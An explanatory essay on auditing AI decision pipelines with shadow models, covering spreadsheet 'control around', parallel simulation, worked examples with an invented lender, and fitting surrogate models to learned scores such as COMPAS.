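# Auditing an AI decision pipeline with a shadow model, and where the method fails for learned components

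## Shadow models and the parts of an AI decision pipeline

A shadow model is a second model that an auditor builds or commissions to check a first one. It takes the same inputs as the system under audit and should give the same outputs. *Shadow model*, the Association of Corporate Treasurers' short guide for reviewers of financial models, attributes a mismatch to an error in one of the models, errors in both, or something important that the reviewer has not understood.

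The technique comes from spreadsheets and financial models, where someone wrote every step as a formula and an auditor can write it again. Many organisations now use an AI decision pipeline, a chain of software steps that takes in a case, such as a loan application, and returns a decision. At least one step got its behaviour from training on data, and nobody wrote that behaviour down as a rule. An auditor cannot simply retype such a step, and it is not obvious what a second version would prove.

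### What an audit should establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets applicable standards, or both. They wrote the definition for developers of the most capable AI models, but it fits a lender just as well. Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand (2022), in *Time to audit your AI algorithms*, use a more general definition, in which the auditor gathers and weighs evidence to determine how far the thing under audit corresponds to established criteria.

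Both definitions require a standard from outside the system. For example, if a lender claims that its software rejects every applicant whose debts exceed a certain share of income, an auditor can confirm or refute that claim. Brundage and colleagues call this verification. They use "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a system's properties, such as how often its predictions come true. Both produce a degree of confidence that depends on how much the auditor has had to take on trust.

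### Control through and control around

An auditor can test a system by control through, which means checking its internal formulas, code or mechanisms, or by control around, which means comparing its inputs and outputs with those of a shadow model. In control around, the auditor looks inside the system only to explain a difference. The terms in this sense come from *Spreadsheet assurance by "control around" is a viable alternative* (Ettema, Janssen and de Swart, 2008), which proposed control around for spreadsheets with too many formulas to inspect one at a time.

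In the spreadsheet sense, control around always includes a second calculation of the output. Accountants use similar words for other practices, which can confuse readers searching the literature for the method. As CPA Ireland describes it, auditing "around the computer" meant checking output documents against the source documents. An article in the Journal of Accountancy describes the everyday version, in which auditors print out the relevant records and scrutinise the page. Neither practice involves a second model. For Sandu and colleagues, an internal auditor looks around an AI system by examining its governance and the processes that surround it, and looks through the system by examining the algorithm.

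### An invented lending pipeline

Suppose a lender handles applications for consumer credit with the five steps below. The lender and its numbers are invented.

| Step | Rule | Kind of component |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | Monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax | Explicit |
| Affordability test | Reject if the ratio is above 0.45 | Explicit |
| Probability of default | Estimate from the details of the application, by a model trained on past loans | Learned |
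| Decision | Approve below 0.10, refer to staff from 0.10 to 0.20, reject above 0.20 | Explicit |
| Credit limit | Three times monthly income, up to a maximum of 15,000 | Explicit |

An applicant who earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,400 a month on existing debts has a ratio of 0.35 and passes the affordability test. If the learned component estimates the probability of default at 0.08, the pipeline approves the loan with a limit of 12,000. Another applicant earns 6,000 and pays 1,500, which gives a ratio of 0.25. If the estimate is 0.14, the application goes to a member of staff. If that person approves it, the limit is 15,000, because three times the income is 18,000, which is above the cap. A third applicant earns 3,000 and pays 1,500, which gives a ratio of 0.50. The pipeline rejects that application at the second step, so the learned component never runs.

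Auditors already use examples like this. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* describes a fictional product, SmartLoan-App, in which a trained model produces a risk score and a threshold then sorts applicants into automatic approval, automatic rejection and manual review. The article also notes that the European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties of transparency, risk management and formal assessment. Mixed pipelines are also common outside lending. *Advanced Digital Auditing* (Berghout, Fijneman and colleagues, 2023) includes a chapter in which three auditors at the accounting firm KPMG show trained models and business rules feeding a single decision. They argue that auditing the algorithm alone would make no sense in such a case.

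### Explicit and learned components

An explicit component is a part of the pipeline whose rule somebody has written down as a formula, a threshold or a lookup table. A learned component is a part whose input-output function came from training on data and exists only as stored numbers, called parameters. Four of the lender's five steps are explicit. Anyone can read an explicit rule and work out what it does to a given applicant, although the rule may be a bad one (0.45 may be a poor threshold, for example).

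The UK's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, makes the same distinction in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*. It contrasts traditional algorithms, which produce results from rules built into them, with machine learning models, which develop rules from input data. The office is used to auditing traditional algorithms because their basis is usually transparent. With machine learning, an outsider cannot always tell in advance what rules the training will produce, and much of the field's progress has come from models whose rules are hard to understand or examine.

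A small example shows where the parameters come from. Let the learned component be a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, with a single input $x$: the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. It computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + wx)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of default and $b$ and $w$ are the parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values. The training program takes a past loan, computes $p$, and compares it with the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. It then moves both parameters a little in the direction that would have made the estimate less wrong:

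$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,x, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(y - p)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size that the developer chooses. Suppose $b = -2.0$, $w = 0.30$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and the next loan is from a borrower with two missed payments who later defaulted. The component's estimate for that borrower is 0.20. The update raises $w$ to 0.46 and $b$ to $-1.92$, which raises the estimate to 0.27. Had the borrower repaid, the update would have lowered both $w$ and $b$. The program repeats this over thousands of loans until the parameters change very little. Training a neural network follows the same principle, with up to billions of parameters in many layers.

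An auditor can check some parts of the pipeline against a textbook. A book on lending defines the debt-to-income ratio, so the auditor can see whether the software calculates it correctly. Textbooks also give the general form of logistic regression, but they don't give the value of $w$. Nothing in the theory of lending makes 0.46 correct or incorrect, because the value depends on the loans in the training file, the step size and when training stopped. A lender with different customers would get a different value without having made a mistake.

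Even a small learned model is difficult to check, and size adds to the difficulty. With one input, the auditor can see that $w$ is positive, so more missed payments mean a higher estimate, and can ask whether that is sensible. In a large network, a single parameter rarely has a meaning that anyone could check this way. But even the two-parameter model has no independent statement of what its parameter values should be. The KPMG chapter in Berghout and colleagues treats this as the key difference from testing ordinary software, because training derives the logic from the data, nobody specifies it beforehand, and retraining may change it. The chapter recommends that the auditor examine the developers' assumptions and design decisions, and the quality of the data.

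### What to compare a shadow model with

"The outputs match" can mean several things, depending on what the auditor compares the shadow with.

An auditor can compare the shadow's output with the output of the system as it runs. The shadow's fidelity is how closely the two match, so it can be high even if both are wrong. The auditor can also compare outputs with the specification, a statement of what the output should be that is independent of the system. For the lender's explicit steps, this is the written credit policy. A third option is to wait and compare outputs with what later happened. Bank supervisors call this outcomes analysis, as in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

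Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. Suppose the lender's policy defines the debt-to-income ratio on income before tax, as in the table, but a programmer used income after tax. An applicant earns 5,000 before tax and 3,800 after it, and pays 2,000 a month on debts. Under the policy the ratio is 0.40 and the application should go on to the learned component, but the software computes 0.53 and rejects it. A shadow model that the auditor copied from the code would also compute 0.53, with perfect fidelity, so the audit would miss the mistake. A shadow model built from the policy would expose it. Neither result depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, and software that follows the policy exactly can still reject people who would have repaid.

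The specification for the learned component is less detailed. The lender can define the output, for example as the probability that an applicant will default within a year, but this definition does not specify how to calculate the value for a particular applicant, so an auditor cannot recalculate it. The auditor can use the written policy to confirm that a score of 0.14 leads to referral, but not to determine whether the score should have been 0.09, in which case the applicant would have received the loan without anyone looking at the file.

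Outcomes can help here, but only for groups of borrowers. If one borrower with an estimate of 0.08 defaults, that does not show the estimate was wrong. If 1,000 borrowers had estimates close to 0.08, about 80 of them should default, and 200 defaults would be strong evidence that the component is inaccurate. The evidence also arrives late and is incomplete. The KPMG authors in Berghout and colleagues point out that it takes 30 years to validate a predicted probability of default on a mortgage, and that a firm that screens job candidates by algorithm will never learn how the rejected ones would have performed. The invented lender has the same gap, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot repay or default.

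### Four ways to get a second version

An auditor who wants a second version of the pipeline, or of some part of it, can get one in four ways.

- A rebuilt shadow is a model that the auditor writes afresh from formulas, documents or stated rules.
- A fitted shadow is a simpler model that the auditor estimates from the audited system's own inputs and outputs; researchers also call it a surrogate or a mimic model.
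- A rerun copy is the same set of trained parameters, which the auditor runs again.
- A retrained copy is a new model that the auditor trains on the same data as the original, or on similar data.

An auditor can make a fitted shadow with only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. A rerun copy requires the parameters, and a retrained copy requires training data. Rebuilding a step requires a written rule, which the lender has for four of its steps but not for the one that estimates default.

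The question is whether control around can audit a pipeline with a learned component, and what an auditor could justifiably conclude if the pipeline agreed with any of these second versions. No published study appears to apply the spreadsheet method by name to an AI system. The closest procedure is what the KPMG chapter in Berghout and colleagues calls replicating functionality. The auditor develops a similar or simpler reference algorithm and compares its performance with that of the algorithm under audit. According to the chapter, this requires deep expertise in data science and access to the client's training and test data, and its feasibility depends heavily on the type and complexity of the algorithm.

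## The case for auditing by rebuilding and comparing outputs

Accountants were checking their clients' programs by rebuilding them before electronic spreadsheets existed. *New techniques in computer program verification* (Mair, 1971) describes how auditors at the accounting firm Touche Ross wrote a second program, independent of the client's, ran it on the client's own files and transactions, and compared the two sets of results. Mair called this parallel simulation. His article already contains most of the arguments that people now give for the method, along with several warnings.

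### Parallel simulation

Mair compared five ways to find out whether a business program works. The cheapest was auditing around the computer, which means checking results by hand against source documents. It often failed on large systems, where a sample could easily miss the fault, as when a programmer at a savings institution diverted fractions of pennies from depositors' interest. Auditors could also read the program's code or study a flowchart of its logic. Either method required an expert in both auditing and programming. Mair thought reading code had little value, because a reader who doesn't already know what to look for will probably overlook the obscure cases.

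Many auditors instead used test decks, which are sets of invented transactions that the auditor runs through the client's program. Mair objected mainly that the designer of a test deck usually follows the design of the program, so the tests have the same gaps as the program. At one commercial bank, a test deck confirmed that every check in the instalment-loan program worked as specified. A separate analysis then found loans with negative balances, one of them for $30,000. Negative balances are improbable on such loans, so nobody had built a check for them, and the test deck did not include such a case.

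With parallel simulation, the fifth technique, the auditor starts from a knowledge of payroll or depreciation in general and can get by with knowing little about the client's program. The second program can also process an entire file, where a person with a desk calculator would have to sample. And it can leave a lot out, since the auditor rebuilds only the calculations that matter to the accounts. Mair divided the work into six steps:

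1. Define the problem, by deciding which functions of the client's system are essential to accurate financial reporting. They may be calculations, such as payroll deductions, or controls, such as a report of overdrawn accounts.
2. Draw the logic of the second program as a flowchart, which took between fifteen minutes and two hours.
3. Write the program. Touche Ross had its own software for this, STRATA, and coding in it usually took less than a tenth of the time needed in COBOL, a common business programming language.
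4. Debug the second program on part of a live file.
5. Run it on the full data and print the exceptions, meaning the cases where the two programs disagree.
6. Find the reason for each exception.

In one of Mair's examples, the second program for a manufacturer's payroll turned up paychecks for people whose identification codes marked them as laid off. The auditors found that the client's program never checked an employee's status before issuing a paycheck. A person reading the code could easily have missed this because the fault was an omission. A second program copied from the client's code would have missed it too.

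The exceptions at another company were false alarms. Some employees had asked for larger deductions from their pay than the law required. The auditor didn't know about these requests and had programmed the normal percentages, so the second program flagged deductions that were correct. Mair saw a trade-off in which an auditor who spends less time learning about the system will spend more time on differences that turn out to be harmless.

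Mair also warned about which data the auditor reruns. A full year includes everything that happened that year, but selected pay periods have to be representative of the year and include the unusual transactions that could matter. Mair suggested adding invented transactions to the real ones, so the test deck would still be used as a supplement. A program's tables could also be too big for STRATA to duplicate the processing directly, as with one manufacturer's payroll program that looked up health-insurance deductions in a table of hundreds of medical plans.

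Mair reported that, over hundreds of engagements, parallel simulation had produced the most reliable results at the lowest cost whenever a program needed automated checking. He gave no figures, and he was writing about his own firm's software. The payroll case is better evidence because it shows in detail how a second program found a fault that its authors had not thought of.

Auditors elsewhere had a lower opinion of working from inputs and outputs. Lainhart and Snyder worked for the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending. Their 1977 article, *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, called auditing around the computer probably the cheapest and easiest approach, and the least effective. They were criticizing the older practice of reconciling documents with reports, so some of the criticism does not apply to parallel simulation, but two of their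 points do. A comparison can show that a record went missing without showing where in the system it disappeared. And if the auditor follows only normal transactions, the system's checks for abnormal ones never run.

### Control around for spreadsheets

Ettema, Janssen and de Swart, three researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, brought the idea to spreadsheets in 2001. They started from how long inspection takes. *Breaking Out of the Cell* (Hellman, 2008) repeats their figures of 500 to 1,500 distinct formulas in a moderately sized spreadsheet and about 3 minutes for an experienced auditor to check each one, which gives 25 to 75 hours. (A formula copied along a row counts once.) A bigger or badly structured spreadsheet can take more than a fortnight, because the work is hard to divide between auditors.

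These estimates roughly fit a later account of the trade, Croll's *Spreadsheet Audit Methodologies in the City of London* (2007). Croll reports that the spreadsheets behind large financial deals had between 1,000 and 10,000 unique formulas, sometimes more, and that a review took from 25 to many hundreds of hours. At 3 minutes each, 10,000 formulas would take 500 hours. Croll adds that auditors typically received the spreadsheet a few days before the deal was due to close.

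In control around, the auditor writes a shadow model in a modelling language, where formulas refer to quantities by name, such as "net income", instead of by spreadsheet cell, such as C38. The auditor links the shadow's inputs to the spreadsheet's data cells so that both models can run on the same scenarios. Hellman also reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers had collected many formulas that recur across spreadsheets. An auditor with a library of tested formulas does not have to write and check them again, but a mistake in a library formula would appear in every shadow that uses it.

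Because the formulas in such a shadow are easier to read than the spreadsheet's, Hellman proposes that companies write their models in plain language and generate the spreadsheets from them, as his own company's software did. This might well prevent errors, but it would not replace the audit, because a company that adopted the shadow as its main model would no longer have a second one to compare it with.

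### Three formulas in place of 23

The 2001 paper illustrates the method with a company that is planning a communications network. The company wants the plan's net present value, which is the sum of all future cash flows after reducing the later ones to reflect the cost of waiting for the money. The plan covers 20 years and has three scenarios for traffic. The spreadsheet has a worksheet for each year, with its own formula for that year's net revenues, and the final formula draws on cells from 21 worksheets. An auditor who inspects it has at least 23 distinct formulas to check. The shadow has three:

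$$I_t = \sum_{o,d} D_{od}\,c \ \text{ in the first year, and } 0 \text{ afterwards}$$

$$F_{st} = V_{odts}\,M_{od} - I_t$$

$$N_s = \sum_t \frac{F_{st}}{(1+r)^{t-2001}}$$

Here $o$ and $d$ are the origin and destination of a route, $t$ is the year and $s$ is the scenario. Investment $I$ is the length $D$ of every route times a cost per mile $c$. The cash flow $F$ is traffic volume $V$ times gross margin $M$, minus investment. The net present value $N$ is the sum of the yearly cash flows, discounted at the rate $r$. Ettema and colleagues consider these formulas easy to audit because there are few of them and they are written in whole words in the modelling language.

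The second formula, as printed, has a mistake in it. The left side is the cash flow of the whole network in one year, but the right side refers to a single route, and nothing adds the routes together. There is also a problem with the price. The paper declares a price per byte as one of the shadow's inputs, and none of the three formulas uses it. This does no harm if the margin is an amount of money per byte. If the margin is a share of the price, the formula should be

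$$F_{st} = \sum_{o,d} P\,M_{od}\,V_{odts} - I_t$$

where $P$ is the price. The slip may exist only in the write-up. Still, an auditor who used the printed version would be chasing differences that had nothing to do with the spreadsheet, so the shadow needs checking as well. In fairness to the method, a reader can spot both problems in a few minutes, which would be much harder with the same formula spread over 20 worksheets.

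### Two errors that cancel

A small version of the network, with invented numbers, shows what the comparison can and can't detect. It has two routes and two years, the price is 2, and the margin is a share of the price.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Volume in year one | 100 | 200 |
| Volume in year two | 110 | 220 |

The company invests 150 in the first year and discounts at 10%. Revenue net of costs in year one is $2 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 200) = 260$, which leaves 110 after the investment. In year two it is $2 \times (0.5 \times 110 + 0.4 \times 220) = 286$, which is worth 260 after discounting. The net present value is $110 + 260 = 370$. A shadow model that left out the price of 2 would give a net present value of 110 and make a correct spreadsheet look wrong.

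Now suppose someone has pointed a formula at the wrong cell, so the spreadsheet uses route A's margin for both routes in year two. The cash flow for that year rises to 330, or 300 after discounting, and the spreadsheet gives a net present value of 410, while the shadow gives 370. The auditor knows something is wrong with the spreadsheet without reading any of its formulas, and can start looking for the error.

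Suppose the spreadsheet also overstates the investment by 40. Its net present value then falls back to 370 and exactly matches the shadow model's, but both errors remain. The company might decide how much to borrow using an investment figure that is 27% too high.

A different set of inputs can separate the two models again, but not every change will do it:

| Inputs | Shadow | Spreadsheet with both errors |
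|---|---|---|
| As given | 370 | 370 |
| Year-two volume doubled on both routes | 630 | 670 |
| Year-two volume doubled on route A only | 470 | 470 |
| No traffic in year two | 110 | 70 |

If route B's volume in year two is $k$ times its original value, the wrong margin adds $40k$ to the net present value, while the investment error always subtracts 40. The two cancel only when $k = 1$. Doubling the traffic on route A changes both models by the same amount, because the spreadsheet has the right margin for that route, so this test reveals neither error. Setting the second year's traffic to zero is the most informative test in the table, because it removes the margin error and leaves only the investment error of 40. The auditor could also have compared the cash flows for each year, which were 110 and 286 in the shadow model and 70 and 330 in the spreadsheet.

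The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2022) recommends tests of this sort, including reducing a model to its most basic scenario, varying the inputs within realistic limits, and varying them to extreme or implausible values.

### When a second model costs less

Whether a shadow saves time depends on the shape of the spreadsheet. Inspecting $n$ distinct formulas at 3 minutes each takes $3n$ minutes. Suppose the shadow has $m$ formulas that take $b$ minutes each to write and check, and that the auditor needs another $S$ minutes to link the data, choose scenarios and explain differences. The shadow is cheaper when

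$$S + bm < 3n$$

The example in the 2001 paper shows how the method works, but the company would probably not save any time by using it. Inspecting the 23 formulas takes 69 minutes. The shadow would take 150 minutes, assuming 10 minutes for each of its three formulas and two hours for everything else, and that estimate seems optimistic.

Each additional year adds a worksheet with its own formula to the spreadsheet, while the shadow still has three formulas, because they apply to any year. If the spreadsheet has one formula per year and one per scenario, a plan over $T$ years takes $3(T + 3)$ minutes to inspect, and the two methods take equally long at 47 years. Few plans run that long, but formulas can also multiply across regions and scenarios. A company with a separate formula for each combination of 20 years, five regions and three scenarios has 300 formulas, which take 15 hours to inspect.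 The shadow needs one more index and perhaps some extra time for linking the data. The economic argument for control around is strongest for models like this, in which the same calculation recurs along several dimensions. It is weak for a spreadsheet with 300 formulas that all do different things, because the shadow would need nearly as many.

Shadow models also have an advantage over inspection in repeated audits, because an auditor who returns to the same model can reuse the shadow. Mair noted that defining the problem was usually the longest part of the work, at least in the first year. Inspectors can also build on earlier work, which reduces this advantage. Croll describes reviewers using comparison software to find what has changed between two versions of a spreadsheet.

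Writing a second model takes less work than it did in 2001. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from ICAEW, the English and Welsh institute of chartered accountants, quotes the modelling specialist Ian Schnoor, who dates the first AI tools that could build strong financial models to February 2026. The institute still advises close human review, because the tools make mistakes. In the inequality above, $b$ falls a lot and $S$ falls less, since a person still has to decide what to test and find out why two results differ. Inspection may also take less work. Forvis Mazars' *Credible model audit for the AI era* reports that large language models are now used to build and review spreadsheets, and warns that they can produce plausible but unreliable results on complex logic. If the same AI tool wrote the spreadsheet and the shadow, the two might well share mistakes.

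### Shadow modelling against cell-by-cell review

Firms that audit financial models disagree about how much a shadow model can do. Forvis Mazars, an accounting firm, has used shadow models for over 17 years and presents them as better than cell-by-cell review, in which an analyst inspects the formulas one after another. Nobody can prove that such a review has caught every error, even if a second analyst repeats it. Forvis Mazars' *Professional model audit* describes how the firm instead puts the client's inputs into its own template and investigates every discrepancy until the two models fully reconcile, which may mean correcting the client's model or just explaining the difference. The firm also says that analysts concentrate better when solving a puzzle than when reading cells all day.

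Operis, a firm that specialises in financial models, deliberately calculates the client's outputs by a different route. Its *Model audit the why and the how* gives an example of an error this catches, a cost that the spreadsheet deducts twice, in cells on different sheets. Each deduction looks correct on its own, and if two people have divided the sheets between them, neither may see both. In the small network above, deducting the investment of 150 a second time would reduce the net present value from 370 to 220. The shadow model would still give 370, so the auditors would know they had missed something.

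BDO, another accounting firm, takes the opposite view. Its *Financial Model Assurance and Review* warns that rebuilding alone "is not enough", because a shadow will not find latent issues that may only become evident when it is too late. Suppose the company has typed 150 into the investment cell instead of a formula. The spreadsheet's outputs match the shadow's in every test that leaves the routes unchanged. Then somebody adds 20 miles to route B, and the investment stays at 150. An inspector who reads the cell sees the problem at once, but the shadow would reveal it only if the auditor thought to vary the distances.

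Both camps cite Raymond Panko's work from 2000. Croll cites it for the view that independent cell-by-cell inspection is almost the only process that can find errors systematically, and Forvis Mazars cites it for the finding that such techniques may identify only about half of all errors. These claims are compatible, because inspection could be the most systematic method anyone had studied and still miss half the errors. But we can't infer from either claim what share a shadow model would find. A fair test would be to plant known errors in a set of spreadsheets and give the spreadsheets to both kinds of auditor. None of the firms offers such a result in support of its method.

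The firms' methods differ less in practice than in their marketing. Forvis Mazars uses inspection as a complementary procedure where it thinks this appropriate. BDO tests all cells and also re-performs calculations in the highest-risk areas. Operis criticises cell-by-cell checking as tedious, yet its formal audit covers the integrity and logic of the entire model, "leaving no element unscrutinised". All three have a commercial interest in promoting their methods, and Forvis Mazars points out that anyone may use the title of model auditor. Their use of more than one method is still informative because they accept financial liability for their opinions (Operis typically offers £5 million to £10 million).

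The National Audit Office, a public auditor with no such service to sell, also recommends more than one method. Its framework suggests that reviewers could recalculate a model independently, perhaps in different software, build a simplified version and compare results, or test the calculations directly. The office's *What makes a super model* describes a full rebuild of a model that the UK tax authority uses to estimate revenue from North Sea oil and gas. The model simulates activity in such detail that errors are easy to miss. The auditors rebuilt it independently in R, then used their version to produce their own estimate and investigate differences. They call this approach a "gold standard" but do not report which errors it uncovered, so the case is better evidence that auditors can rebuild a complex model than that rebuilding finds more mistakes. Their working copy also let them change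 several inputs at once and run thousands of simulations to see how far the tax estimate might plausibly move, which inspection could not have shown.

### The conditions the method relies on

The laid-off employees and the cancelling errors both show that an auditor needs data that include cases in which the two models would disagree if one of them were wrong. In a spreadsheet, the auditor can often work out which cases those are, because the formulas show which inputs affect which outputs. A reader of the network model, for example, can see that only route B's traffic would expose a wrong margin on route B.

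The outputs must also be repeatable. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to checking analysis, says the same inputs should produce the same outputs, but that exact matches may be impossible if a method includes a random element. The auditor of such a model must decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate, and any error smaller than that will go undetected. A model can also change between audits. Mair was willing to rely on a tested program because it would do the same thing every time, but insisted on testing it again after every modification.

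The AQuA Book requires the person who checks an analysis to be independent of the person who produced it, with a degree of separation that depends on what is at stake. A shadow model's rules must also come from an independent source. An auditor who copies the after-tax mistake from the invented lender's code will miss it, even if the auditor works for another firm. Operis therefore compares each assumption with the contracts that govern the deal. But Croll found that more often than not a financial spreadsheet had no specification, and that the legal documents for a deal reflected the spreadsheet and not necessarily the other way round. An auditor who builds a shadow model from such documents is partly copying the model under audit.

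This method assumes that somebody can state the rule. Payroll law, loan contracts and the definition of net present value all exist outside any particular program, so an auditor who has never seen the client's software can still write down what it should calculate. An auditor could likewise rebuild the invented lender's four explicit steps from the credit policy in an afternoon. The learned component meets the method's other conditions more easily. The lender can run it twice on the same application and get the same score, and can supply as many test cases as the auditor wants, but there is no written rule to rebuild it from. The auditor has to build a second version from something else, and the most accessible material is the component's own inputs and outputs.

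## The case for fitting a shadow model to a learned component

Nobody wrote a formula for the lender's default estimate, but an auditor who collects enough applications and the component's estimates for them can fit a formula that gives almost the same results. The argument for fitted shadows is that this formula can stand in for the missing one if it is short enough to read and follows the component closely. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) warn in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* that a surrogate too simple to approximate the black box cannot reliably explain it.

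### How to fit a shadow

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* sets out the procedure for insurers: train the black box, run a dataset through it, then train a readable model to predict the black box's outputs. An auditor arrives when the black box already exists, and needs a test at the end:

1. Gather inputs and outputs. These can be past applications with their scores or, if the lender allows queries, applications that the auditor invents.
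2. Choose a class of readable models, such as linear formulas or small decision trees.
3. Within that class, find the model with the smallest average squared difference from the component's outputs.
4. Measure fidelity on held-out cases, meaning cases that the auditor did not use in step 3.

The shadow model is fitted to the component's estimates, not to whether borrowers repaid, so it copies the component's errors too.

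When the output is a probability $p$, auditors often fit its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.20 has −1.39 and 0.08 has −2.44. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the same change in an input has to move the probability less near the ends of the scale. Log-odds have no such limits, so a model is easier to describe as a sum of separate effects. The invented lender's logistic regression is $b + wx$ on this scale.

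A common measure of fidelity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - s(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the component's output for case $i$, $s(x_i)$ is the shadow's output, and $\bar f$ is the average of the component's outputs. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the two agree on every case. A shadow that always gave the average would score 0, and a worse one would have a negative $R^2$.

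Suppose the auditor gives the lender's component five applications that differ only in the number of missed payments. The log-odds below are invented.

| Missed payments | Component | Straight-line shadow | Shadow with a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −3.16 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −2.6 | −2.52 | −2.6 |
| 2 | −2.2 | −1.88 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.24 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.60 | −0.6 |

The best straight line is $-3.16 + 0.64x$. Its squared differences from the component add up to 0.192, the component's squared differences from its own average add up to 4.288, and so $R^2$ is 0.955. That sounds high, but the line misses the most interesting thing in the table. Each missed payment adds 0.4 to the log-odds except the third, which adds 1.2. If the auditor allows the shadow one step, the formula becomes $-3.0 + 0.4x$, plus 0.8 from the third missed payment on, and it fits perfectly. The difference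 also affects decisions. With two missed payments the component's estimate is just under 0.10, which means approval, while the straight line gives 0.13, which means referral to staff. (A real audit would use far more cases and hold some of them out.)

The choice of model class therefore limits what the auditor can find. A richer class matches the component more closely but is harder to read. Herbinger and colleagues study a compromise, a tree that sorts cases into regions and fits a separate linear formula in each. Besides fidelity, they measure the number of regions, because a person has to understand them, and whether the algorithm finds the same regions again after small changes in the data. Tree algorithms often don't, and an auditor shouldn't read much into a shadow model's structure if it changes with every new sample.

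### Fitting from records, without queries

Companies that sell scores often do not let outsiders submit test cases. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) worked out what an auditor can do with records alone. They assume the auditor has each person's score, the later outcome, and at least some of the inputs for a set of past cases. These cases may not be the developers' training data.

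They fit two models to this file. The mimic model is a fitted shadow, and its training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(s(x_i) - f(x_i)\right)^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is now the score of person $i$, $s(x_i)$ is the mimic model's version of it and $n$ is the number of people. The outcome model ignores the scores and learns to predict what really happened. Its training should make the following quantity as large as possible:

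$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\,y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log (1-q_i)\,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event, such as a default, took place and 0 if it did not, and $q_i$ is the probability that the outcome model gave to the event. The quantity rises when the model gives a high probability to what happened. (As a loss to minimise, it needs a minus sign, which the equation in the paper lacks.)

Both models are sums of separate effects:

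$$\text{prediction} = c + \sum_j h_j(z_j) + \sum_{j<k} h_{jk}(z_j, z_k)$$

The prediction is on a suitable scale, $c$ is a constant, $z_j$ is the person's value for input $j$, and each $h_j$ is a curve for one input, which the auditor can plot. The $h_{jk}$ terms cover pairs of inputs that act together. Because the terms are added, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and see where the score rates an age group as riskier than its recorded outcomes suggest. There is no obvious way to do this with two random forests. Tan and colleagues also retrain both models on many splits of the data to get a margin of error for each difference. Some scores first need nonlinear rescaling, such as a Chicago police score that was almost unrelated to outcomes below 350 and rose steeply with them above it.

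The outcome model is somewhat more independent of the score under audit than a fitted shadow model, because it is not fitted to that score. It is still only as reliable as the recorded outcomes.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a scoring rule they already knew. Other researchers had proposed the rule to estimate how likely a person stopped by the New York police is to have a weapon. It gives three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one if a further reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded inputs, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy test, because the score is itself a sum of separate effects.

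The Chicago score rates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police published 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight. The mimic model was given all 16 and assigned no importance to the eight that the police said they had left out, including race and sex. Those eight inputs did help the outcome model predict shootings, so they contained information that the score could have used.

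### COMPAS and missing inputs

The best-known case in the paper is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people from Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the number of previous offences but disagreed elsewhere. The scores were higher than the outcomes supported for African Americans and for women, and lower for white people and for men. Defendants aged 18 and 19 had low scores, although their risk seemed to be the highest.

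Tan and colleagues caution that these gaps have several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20, and only 19% were women, so either model could be wrong about these groups. Past discrimination may also have shaped the recorded outcomes, and COMPAS may use inputs missing from the file.

Good evidence supports that last possibility. The mimic model's typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, which is poor. A random forest, which is much more flexible, did no better, so the additive form was probably not the problem. The amount of training data also made little difference. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 raised it to just 2.1.

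Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses some fact that predicts reoffending and the file omits it, the mimic model and the outcome model should make errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the two sets of errors had a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13, while for the other scores in the paper it was close to zero. The test would miss an input that changes the score but has nothing to do with reoffending, which an auditor would particularly want to know about. Omitting such an input would cause errors only in the mimic model, so there would be no correlation.

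A different analysis of COMPAS, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), argues that ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. It tries to isolate the effect of age and concludes that COMPAS probably does not depend heavily on criminal history or on proxies for race. The mimic model could fit a curved relationship with age, so the criticism of ProPublica does not apply to it directly. But a shadow with a typical error of 2 points on a 10-point scale can't settle the disagreement, and a better shadow may be impossible if the file lacks important inputs.

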